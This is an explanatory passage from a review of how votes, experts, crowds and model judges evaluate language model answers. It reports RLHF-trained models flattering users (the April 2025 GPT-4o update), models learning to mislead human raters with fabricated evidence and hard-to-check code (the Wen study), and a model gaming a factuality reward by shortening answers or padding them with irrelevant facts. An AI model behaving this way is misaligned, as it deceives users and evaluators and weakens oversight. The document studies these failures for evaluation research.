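Experts in the same field often disagree. Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters. It ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, far above the 0.08 between Wu and Aji's crowd workers and experts but well short of consensus. The researchers do not regard this disagreement as error. Experts who notice the same faults may still weigh completeness, accuracy and clarity differently when they must choose one winner.

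*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar problem with answers based on retrieved documents. Neither crowd workers nor experts produced a reliable vote, partly because some pairs were too similar to tell apart. Experts chose the neutral option more often, while crowd workers tended to avoid it. Choosing neutral may be the more honest response to two nearly equal answers, but this difference means the two groups can disagree even when they see the answers in much the same way.

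Experts are likely to disagree most where no fact can settle the matter. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals on criteria such as innovation and market size. Without examples, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%, which suggests that the experts were scoring in very different ways. Giving the model each expert's own description of their criteria made its predictions worse for seven of the nine. The experts wrote these descriptions after scoring, so they may have been explaining their decisions in hindsight. Either way, experts may not apply the standards they describe.

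People who know a subject very well don't check everything either. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked ten scientists and engineers to judge a model's answers to questions about their own papers. When they commented freely, in the first part of a two-hour session, all ten noticed places where the model had misunderstood a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as false author names or page numbers, apparently because the model had got that expert's own name wrong.

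In the second part, the scientists went through a checklist of possible errors, and eight of them found invented citation details, up from one, according to the paper's table (the text names only five). They had known their papers just as well in the first part, but had been reading for the science and had not thought to check the references. The researchers did not count how many such errors each scientist could have found, and a second reading might have helped even without the checklist. But the increase is hard to explain by rereading alone, since the scientists found few new errors of most other kinds.

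People without domain knowledge can also notice problems that experts miss. While developing the checklist, the team had two domain experts and a model developer describe the faults in 68 answers. Of the 49 types of comment, 20 came from both the experts and the developer, 15 only from the experts and 14 only from the developer. The developer paid more attention to how the model extracted information and handled different formats. The experts recognised, for instance, that an answer about testing a microphone array had left out the first and main test.

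Cost limits how widely developers can use experts. Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 a judgement, or $845 for all 260. Łajewska and colleagues paid their crowd workers $3 for ten answers, about a tenth as much per item. At Xu and colleagues' rate, expert verdicts on Wu and Aji's 5,280 comparisons would cost $17,160 and, at 15 to 30 minutes each, take 1,320 to 2,640 hours. The actual cost would probably be higher, because that rate comes to only $6.50 to $13 an hour and many specialists would expect more.

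Experts are expensive, so studies tend to have very few in each field, and one person's taste can decide a result. In law, Xu and colleagues found a 90% preference for GPT-3's answers over popular human ones, based on one expert's judgments of ten pairs.

Finally, experts may want different things from an answer than the people who asked. Many of the questions in Xu and colleagues' study came from a forum where people want simple explanations. A specialist may reward an answer for covering every cause of baldness, while the person who asked would rather have a shorter one that covers the main cause. Martin-Boyle and colleagues similarly distinguish testing what a system can do, for which they used experts, from testing whether an answer meets the needs of the person who asked. Experts can better judge whether an explanation is correct, but they may misjudge whether a beginner could follow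 it.

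## What happens when models are trained or selected on votes

Developers use votes to measure finished models, to train models, and to choose the best-scoring version for release. When votes are used for training or selection, mistakes that raters share affect what the model writes, and a new round of votes from similar raters may show an improvement that isn't there.

### How RLHF amplifies a small mistake

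RLHF starts with the same kind of pairwise preferences as a leaderboard. Developers use them to fit a reward model, usually a second language model that gives any answer a numerical score. The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, but replaces each model's coefficient with a score $r(x,y)$ for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain, the ideal result of this process is

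$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the model would have written the answer before RLHF, and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards high scores.

Because the reward is in the exponent, a slight preference can have a large effect. In the earlier invented example, a correct answer got 46% of votes against a more polished one with a factual error. A reward model that reproduces those votes scores the wrong answer higher by $\ln(54/46)$, or about 0.16. Suppose the model originally writes the polished wrong answer 20% of the time and the correct one 80% of the time:

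| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (before RLHF) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |

Developers can get a similar effect without changing the model by having it write several answers and showing the user only the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, so even a tiny preference for the wrong answer is enough to get it selected. In this example, the best of ten drafts would be wrong unless all ten were correct, so the user would have an 89% chance of seeing a wrong answer.

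By the same arithmetic, training would have made the wrong answer rarer if raters had preferred the correct one, which is why RLHF can work well. Shapira and colleagues prove that a fault becomes more common only when it tends to occur in the original model's high-reward answers. If the original model almost never makes a particular mistake, training has very little to amplify.

The main concern is sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's belief even when it is wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of human preference data in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards were often higher for agreement and that this predicted how the model's behaviour would change. An assertive tone may spread in the same way, although the evidence from Llama 2 is preliminary.

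### An experiment with human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The raters, 35 native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could read the passage. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model-written program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model they were judging had been through RLHF.

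For the questions, the researchers used a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and a general one trained on about 39,000 Chatbot Arena preferences. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This was a reasonable substitute because students in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one human and another.

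The researchers then compared 250 outputs on each task before and after RLHF:

| Measure | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs raters accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

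The models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. The last row covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a different mix of items does not explain the increase.

Lack of effort does not explain the errors either. Students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but the programs were harder to read. One passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test its rater wrote. The program written before RLHF for the same problem passed 58.3% and was clear enough for raters to find the mistake. On the reading questions, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence, including statistics, was more convincing.

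Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding actual correctness, meaning the right choice on a question or a program that passed all its tests. Accuracy then improved, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose far less than under the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that the problem lies mainly in what developers reward. The evidence is weaker for the reading questions, because the reward didn't depend on the quality of the argument. The model's explanations stayed unconvincing and raters often chose "unsure", so they may have avoided being misled because the model argued badly.

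Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs in the set-up may explain much of the result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. A model trained this way can still learn to persuade, but it has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

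Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer base model and giving both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened its passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but does not fully explain why accuracy originally fell. They used no human raters, so they did not test whether people would still accept more wrong answers. They examined the programming task less closely, but found that the code had cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

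Wen and colleagues told these critics that they limited information deliberately, because real raters cannot check everything. This fairly describes many crowd workers, who see an answer without any sources. It is a weaker reason for withholding most of the passage from the model, which a developer would normally try to avoid. The experiment shows convincingly what RLHF can do when the reward contains almost no information about truth, but the effect probably wouldn't be the same size with better training. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

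### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

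Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations found no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares reactions to two versions, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

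The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new reward had also trained the model to give answers users liked. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this kind of circular evaluation in 2019. The expert testers gave a more independent check because they judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, though they could not say exactly what was wrong.

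OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B results are good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some updates early. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

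It is not certain that the thumbs data caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed only that reward. Users also have more reason than crowd workers to reward agreement, because the model is agreeing with their own opinions. Still, OpenAI saw favourable preference results for a model it withdrew within days.

### Choosing the best of many variants

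A developer can also gain from votes without training on them. Suppose it enters ten identical copies of a model in an arena and publishes only the highest rating. If the true rating is $R$ and each measured rating has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected maximum is

$$E[\max(R_1,\dots,R_{10})] \approx R + 1.54\sigma$$

With $n$ decisive votes against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are known, $\sigma$ is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ rating points. That is 11 points for 1,000 votes, so the best of ten copies would appear about 17 points too good:

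| Identical copies tested | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the expected noise. That is correct, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, but a developer can still benefit from this noise by publishing the higher score and discarding the other.

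Real variants also differ in how much voters like them. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of $s$, the best of ten measured ratings is on average $1.54\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$ above the variants' mean, and only a fraction $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$ of that gap should remain in a new set of votes. With $s = 20$ and $\sigma = 11$, the winner's measured rating is about 35 points above the mean, of which about 27 points reflect a real difference and 8 are due to luck.

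This distinction explains much of the disagreement about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated variants of differing strength and reported large gains, but gave conflicting figures of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena replied that these figures depended on the spread in strength, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and expected it to disappear as new votes arrived.

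LMArena considers the lasting part of the gain a benefit because developers learn which version people prefer. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it called optimising for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". That is reasonable if the aim is to please users. But if the variants differ mainly in length or tone, choosing among them favours the style voters like, just as training on votes would. The advantage of style remains after new votes remove the effect of luck, so new votes cannot make the rating a better measure of factual accuracy.

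Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private Meta variants on the arena in March 2025, shortly before Llama 4 came out. In early April, Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, puzzling users who found it worse than models ranked below it. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a likely reason: Meta had entered a slightly different version from the one it released, "optimized for conversationality". More votes would not have fixed this, because people were rating a model that the public could not use. Singh and colleagues did not have the private variants' scores, so nobody outside Meta and LMArena can tell how much choosing among the variants contributed to the ranking.

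Private testing also gives developers more arena conversations to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They found limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge, so the experiment does not show that the win rate would rise as much with human voters.

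Several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena has an interest in defending it. LMArena also denied favouring large companies, and said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, goes further in some respects. Any score that includes votes from before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that shows a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. This requirement addresses the Llama 4 problem. But developers may still test several variants privately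 and withdraw them without publishing their scores, which Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to forbid.

### Rewarding correctness instead

Since 2025, developers of reasoning models have relied heavily on verifiable rewards, which a program can calculate by running code or comparing a final answer with a known solution. These rewards avoid raters' mistakes on the tasks they cover, but they do not make a model accurate about everything else. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) measured hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported claims, on six sets of questions that need long answers. Two reasoning models had higher hallucination rates than comparable models without long reasoning. On average, the rate was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B than for Qwen-2.5-32B.

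The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code neglected factual accuracy. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers the related explanation that rewarding only the final answer encourages overconfidence, because the model isn't penalised for unsupported steps. Their method penalises those steps, and they report fewer hallucinations without a loss of correct answers. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes a similar remedy, tested on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

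A model rewarded directly for factual accuracy can raise its score without giving better answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used an automatic checker that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence. When they rewarded only the share of claims that were correct, the model learned to write much shorter answers, because an answer with one correct claim scores 100%, while one with 45 correct claims out of 50 scores only 90%. When they also rewarded detail, a model could still score well by adding correct facts that didn't address the question. For example, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

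Their final reward for a well-formed answer therefore has three parts:

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, I$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims, $F$ is the number the checker marks as supported, and $I$ is 1 if a model judge picks the answer over one from the original model and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights of detail and overall quality. Training on this reward cut the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of correct facts by 23%, while the model judge still picked the new answers at least half the time.

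That is a large improvement, but the researchers trained and tested with versions of the same checker, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what the checker accepts. The reward also still includes a preference, though it now comes from a model instead of a person. A developer would probably have to keep some kind of preference in the reward, because a list of true statements can be useless to the person who asked.

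Another option is to correct a known bias in the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops RLHF from making a model more sycophantic. To apply it, the developer has to know about the bias and have a way to detect it in each answer, which OpenAI's release process lacked in April 2025.

Developers of commercial models combine several kinds of reward in training. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, but does not give their relative weights. Those weights largely determine how much raters' mistakes affect the finished model. No developer appears to have published a test of whether its current training has reduced the errors that raters fail to notice.

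## Improving the judgement: separate questions, evidence and model assistance

Votes would be a better basis for ranking and training models if raters noticed more factual errors. Researchers have tried changing the question, having raters mark the faulty words, showing them evidence or a model's criticism, and replacing them with a model. Most of these studies measure how much raters agree, because that doesn't require known answers. But raters can agree because they make the same mistakes, so only a test with known answers shows whether they have become more accurate.

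### Asking about accuracy separately

The smallest change is to stop asking only which answer is better overall. Translation researchers have long rated fluency separately from faithfulness to the original, and Wu and Aji applied the idea to their planted-error experiment. They asked which answer was better in accuracy, in helpfulness and in language, and calculated separate Elo ratings for each. Besides the crowd and the experts, they used GPT-4 as a model judge:

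| Kind of answer | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, accuracy | Crowd, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1482 | 1200 | 1056 |
| Correct, 50 words | 1096 | 1158 | 963 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1206 | 993 | 1036 |
| About three major factual errors, 50 words | 710 | 746 | 955 |
| Grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 771 | 1018 | 1015 |

Asking about accuracy separately improved GPT-4's judgement. When asked for an overall verdict, it rated long answers with three minor errors above short correct ones, and its ratings gave the flawed answers an expected score of 65% against the correct ones. When it was asked only about accuracy, the order reversed and that score fell to 28%. GPT-4 could evidently detect many of the errors, but length had outweighed them in its overall verdicts. Its written explanations support this, since it sometimes pointed out the errors in a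 long answer and still preferred it to a short correct one.

The crowd workers did not improve, and Wu and Aji headed their discussion of the results "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!" The workers rated short correct answers at 963 for accuracy and short answers with several major errors at 955, which gives the correct answer an expected score of 51% against the flawed one. Length also affected their accuracy ratings, with long correct answers rated 93 points higher than short correct ones.

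The comparison is slightly unfair to the crowd. GPT-4 answered each question in a separate query, while the workers answered all three about the same pair on one screen, so a general impression could easily influence all three verdicts. Using a different group of workers for each question would reduce this problem, but workers who don't know whether a claim is true, and have no time to check, would still have to rely mostly on a general impression. The experts had less need of a separate question about accuracy, because their accuracy ratings closely matched their overall ones.

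### Criteria that crowds can apply

Crowd workers do better with criteria they can judge from the text alone. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, 420 workers compared answers based on retrieved documents, some written by people and some by GPT-4o. Five workers judged each of 1,352 pairs on seven questions, which makes 47,320 judgements. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but works for any number of raters:

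| Which answer ... | All workers | After removing the least reliable | GPT-4o with the crowd's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| better answers the query? | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| is easier to follow? | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| covers more aspects of the topic? | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| explains things in more detail? | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| is better overall? | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

Across all seven questions, agreement averaged 0.19 before the correction and 0.41 after it. Leaving out the fifth of pairs whose answers were hardest to tell apart raised it to 0.48. Swapping the order of the answers made little difference, and workers agreed as well in the second half of a questionnaire as in the first. They also gave fairly different verdicts on different criteria, unlike Wu and Aji's crowd workers. Agreement was much higher when workers compared two answers than when they scored one at a time,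 which gave only 0.21 after the same correction.

These results are good for questions about coverage and clarity, but they measure consistency, not accuracy. The researchers deliberately left out factual correctness and agreement with the sources, because judging either requires comparing the answer closely with its documents. A confident false answer can satisfy the criterion "better answers the query", even though the wording may sound like it covers truth.

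The correction could do harm if researchers used it on factual errors. It estimated each worker's reliability from the votes alone, without known answers, and removed roughly the lowest quarter. This catches people who click at random, but it can also penalise someone who notices what the others miss. Suppose a worker judges 16 pairs, and in six of them the more polished answer contains an error that only she spots. If the other workers always agree with one another, she contradicts them on six pairs, while someone choosing at random would contradict them on about eight. She would therefore look almost as unreliable as the random clicker, despite being the best fact-checker. Removing her would raise the agreement and make the final verdicts less accurate.

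Researchers can include some response pairs with known errors and judge workers by whether they catch those errors, rather than by how often they agree with other workers. This takes more preparation, but it measures accuracy.

### Marking the words that are wrong

Raters can also highlight each faulty passage, say what kind of fault it is and explain why. A second person can then check their reasoning, which a vote alone does not show.

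Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts in seven fields do this for 698 questions from the Reddit forum for simple explanations. For each question, an expert read a popular human answer and one from GPT-4, marked faults of five types, and chose the better answer. The resulting dataset, HaluQuestQA, contains about 1,800 marks. In one answer about nuclear weapons, an expert marked the statement that uranium is a fairly rare element. The expert cited the World Nuclear Association, which says that many types of rock contain recoverable amounts, so readers can check the mark against the source.

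The experts preferred GPT-4's answers about 81% of the time, but their marks were more informative than that percentage. Both kinds of answer did well on factual accuracy and relevance but often left out important information or gave unhelpful references. GPT-4 also sometimes made up web links, which its win rate doesn't show. On a subset of questions that several experts judged, agreement about the better answer averaged only 0.36, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. Experts may still be able to agree on narrower questions, such as whether a link works.

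The study does not show whether marking made the experts more accurate, because nobody judged the same answers without marking them. The researchers also screened the experts with a trial task and reviewed the marks afterwards, so both steps contributed to the quality of the dataset.

Crowd workers' marks are less reliable. *LLMs as Span Annotators* used workers who had passed a qualification task, gave them detailed guidelines and asked them to mark errors in short summaries of weather data, phone specifications and football results. The workers had the original data, so they did not need to know anything about the subject. The researchers then checked 108 of their marks:

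| Researchers' verdict on the mark | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct | 49 |
| Partially correct | 4 |
| Wrong category of error | 17 |
| Incorrect | 31 |
| Impossible to decide | 7 |

The strict figure of 45% correct is somewhat harsh, because another 21 marks were partly correct or had the wrong label, while 31 were plainly wrong. How harsh it is depends on how the marks are used. A mark with the wrong label can still lead an editor to a problem, but it makes a count of how often a model contradicts its data less accurate.

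Models produced marks of similar quality at a small fraction of the cost. The researchers judged 49.5% of the models' marks correct, although this sample included a harder task, spotting propaganda techniques in news articles. Reasoning models' marks were correct 56.4% of the time. Annotating a thousand summaries cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. But the models' correct marks overlapped with the human ones by only 24%, or 51% when the researchers ignored the type of error. People and models evidently found different problems, which is a good reason to use both. The researchers suggest having models mark the text first and people correct the marks.

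Checking a sample of marks shows how many are wrong, but not how many errors no annotator marked. Highlighting also works poorly for omissions, because annotators can't highlight missing text. Sachdeva and colleagues partly got around this by having experts mark the sentence that should have included more information.

### Giving raters evidence or a critique

Raters can miss most factual errors even when they have access to evidence. When Hosking and colleagues told crowd workers to check facts online, the workers found only about a fifth of the errors. A rater with a search engine has to decide which of perhaps twenty claims to check, and is least likely to choose a false claim that sounds plausible. A written critique can help by directing the rater to a particular claim.

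In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to write short criticisms of summaries. People who read these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They also caught flaws that human writers had planted to make a summary misleading.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) did the same for computer code. Its critic model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and on code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless. But it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported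 fewer false ones, so they mainly helped by filtering out its mistakes.

Whether people can filter out a model's mistakes depends on how convincing those mistakes are. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to check factual claims. Some workers read passages retrieved from a reference source, and others read ChatGPT's explanation of whether the claim was true. The two groups were about equally accurate, and those who read explanations were faster, but they tended to believe the explanation when it was wrong.

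A little arithmetic shows how an average can hide this problem. Suppose an explanation is right with probability $q$, a person follows it with probability $t$, and a person who doesn't follow it is right with probability $b$. If these are independent, the person's accuracy is

$$tq + (1-t)b$$

With the invented values $q = 0.8$, $t = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$, accuracy rises from 60% without help to 76% with it. But on claims that the model explains wrongly, only people who ignore the explanation can be right, so accuracy falls to $0.2 \times 0.6$, or 12%. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this drop and consider the assistance a success.

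This matters more when the assistant and the model under evaluation have learned the same errors. The assistant's explanations would then support the errors that raters most need help with. Using an assistant from another developer may reduce the overlap, though models trained on largely the same web pages can easily repeat the same errors. Si and colleagues also showed people arguments for both sides of a claim. This reduced their trust in wrong explanations, but did not make them significantly more accurate than the retrieved passages did.

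Critiques and explanations are the best-supported ways to make human raters more accurate, at least when they judge summaries, code and single claims. In these tasks, raters have something definite to check against, such as a source text or a program they can run. Arena voters usually have nothing like this when they ask open-ended questions.

### Replacing the rater with a model

Model judges are popular mainly because they are cheap and fast. In the *Viability* study, 10,556 judgements from GPT-4o cost $44.70, or about 0.4 cents each, while human judgements cost nearly 8 cents each, including pilot studies and fees.

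A model judge can also be better than a crowd at noticing errors. In the planted-error experiment, the correct 100-word answer had an expected score of 97% against the version with major errors when GPT-4 judged, 88% when Claude-1 did, 83% when experts did and 59% when the crowd did. GPT-4 might have recognised the errors more easily because it had written the answers, but that would not explain why Claude-1, from a different company, also did well. However, these errors were glaring, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day, and a judge that catches them may miss a subtle mistake in a proof.

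Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) designed *JudgeBench* to test judges on subtler mistakes. They paired an objectively correct answer with a wrong one for difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. Judges had to solve each problem to tell which answer was correct, and those that couldn't had little but style to judge by. Current models solve far more such problems, so they would probably do much better on the same pairs. They may still struggle with questions at the limit of what they can solve, and evaluators tend to use such questions to compare the newest models.

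Questions that call for professional judgement are harder to score, because they have no answer key. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each expert compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo to 25 requests in their field. The researchers ran the judge once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to act as an expert, and later recruited 20 people from Prolific without this training to judge the same answers:

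| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Between experts | 75% | 72% |
| Experts and the ordinary judge | 64% | 60% |
| Experts and the judge acting as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people and the ordinary judge | 80% | 80% |
| Lay people and the judge acting as an expert | 76% | 76% |

The often-quoted agreement of 64% to 68% comes from the judge that was told to act as an expert. This instruction may have made very little difference. All the judge's figures are multiples of 4%, which would be the case if the researchers counted one verdict for each of the 25 requests. If so, the judge agreed with the experts on only one more request in each field with the instruction than without it.

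The judge's closer agreement with lay people is more interesting, but the percentages are not corrected for chance. For example, if the judge and the lay people had each independently chosen GPT-4o's answer nine times out of ten, they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance. The written explanations are better evidence that the judge and the experts had different standards. The judge tended to treat more detail as greater clarity, while experts often wanted a short answer that would not overwhelm a patient. The judge also missed harmful advice. One psychologist strongly objected to an answer that told the user what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms.

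Szymanski and colleagues suggest that models may side with lay people because developers tune them mainly on lay people's preferences. This is plausible, but the study tested only one model as a judge and did not vary its training. Lay people and models might also favour detail for unrelated reasons.

### When agreement is the wrong target

Developers usually test a model judge by how often it agrees with human votes. If those votes are sometimes wrong, agreement is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose people choose correctly 70% of the time on a set of pairs with one correct answer each. A judge that is always right would have only 70% agreement, so it would score lower than a judge that reaches 100% by copying every vote but is right only 70% of the time.

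More generally, if people are right with probability $c$ and the judge agrees with them with probability $a$, the judge's accuracy can lie anywhere between

$$|a + c - 1| \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - |a - c|$$

If crowd workers are right 70% of the time ($c = 0.7$) and the model judge agrees with them 80% of the time ($a = 0.8$), the judge's accuracy can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 50% if the judge disagrees with the workers only where they were right, and 90% if it disagrees only where they were wrong. Crowd workers and GPT-4 both rated the imitation models of 2023 highly, so their agreement did not protect against misjudging those models.

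Improving agreement can even make a judge worse. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a method for bringing a judge's ratings closer to people's. It assumes that the judge's score $Z^l$ depends on the human score $Z^h$ and on a list of features $X$, such as length, sentiment or factual accuracy:

$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^{\top} X$$

The weights $\gamma$ describe how the judge treats each feature differently from people. The researchers estimate $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from a small set of human ratings, then subtract $\gamma^{\top} X$ and divide by $\beta$ to predict what people would have said. They report that this improves agreement with people for six judges on two benchmarks, one made from Chatbot Arena votes.

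The method is useful for predicting votes, but it treats a judge's greater attention to facts as a deviation like any other. Suppose people choose a correct answer over a more polished wrong one 46% of the time, as in an earlier invented example, while the judge does so 70% of the time. On the method's logarithmic scale, with $\beta = 1$ and no ties, those are scores of −0.16 and 0.85. If the features include the factual error, the correction subtracts the difference of about 1.0, and the adjusted judge chooses the wrong answer 54% of the time. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that some gaps between people and models come from human bias, and say their corrections are relative to human preferences.

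Reported agreement also depends on which votes researchers count. Wu and Aji explain that an often-cited figure of about 80% agreement between model judges and people, from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, leaves out ties and inconsistent votes. Including them lowers it to about 60%. They counted every vote in their own experiment, and GPT-4's kappa was 0.11 with the crowd and 0.09 with the experts. In the *Viability* study, GPT-4o's agreement with the crowd was hardly better, even on coverage, where the workers had been most consistent. GPT-4o also tended to favour the same answer on all seven criteria, which suggests that its ratings reflected a single general preference.

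Recent models do much better at applying written rules. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (October 2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human annotators were the three researchers, who served as trained coders, and 165 crowd workers. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. Crowd workers agreed with the coders substantially less. When the researchers clarified vague instructions, agreement rose both among people and between people and the more capable models.

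Nakamura and colleagues argue that there is now little reason to prefer careful human coders to models on quality alone. This is fair for deciding whether a speech belongs in a defined category, where disagreement often means that the text or the rule is ambiguous. Checking a date is different, because three coders and 13 models can all accept a false one. The result also depends somewhat on the instructions, which the researchers drafted with help from GPT-5.5 and which may therefore have been easier for models to apply.

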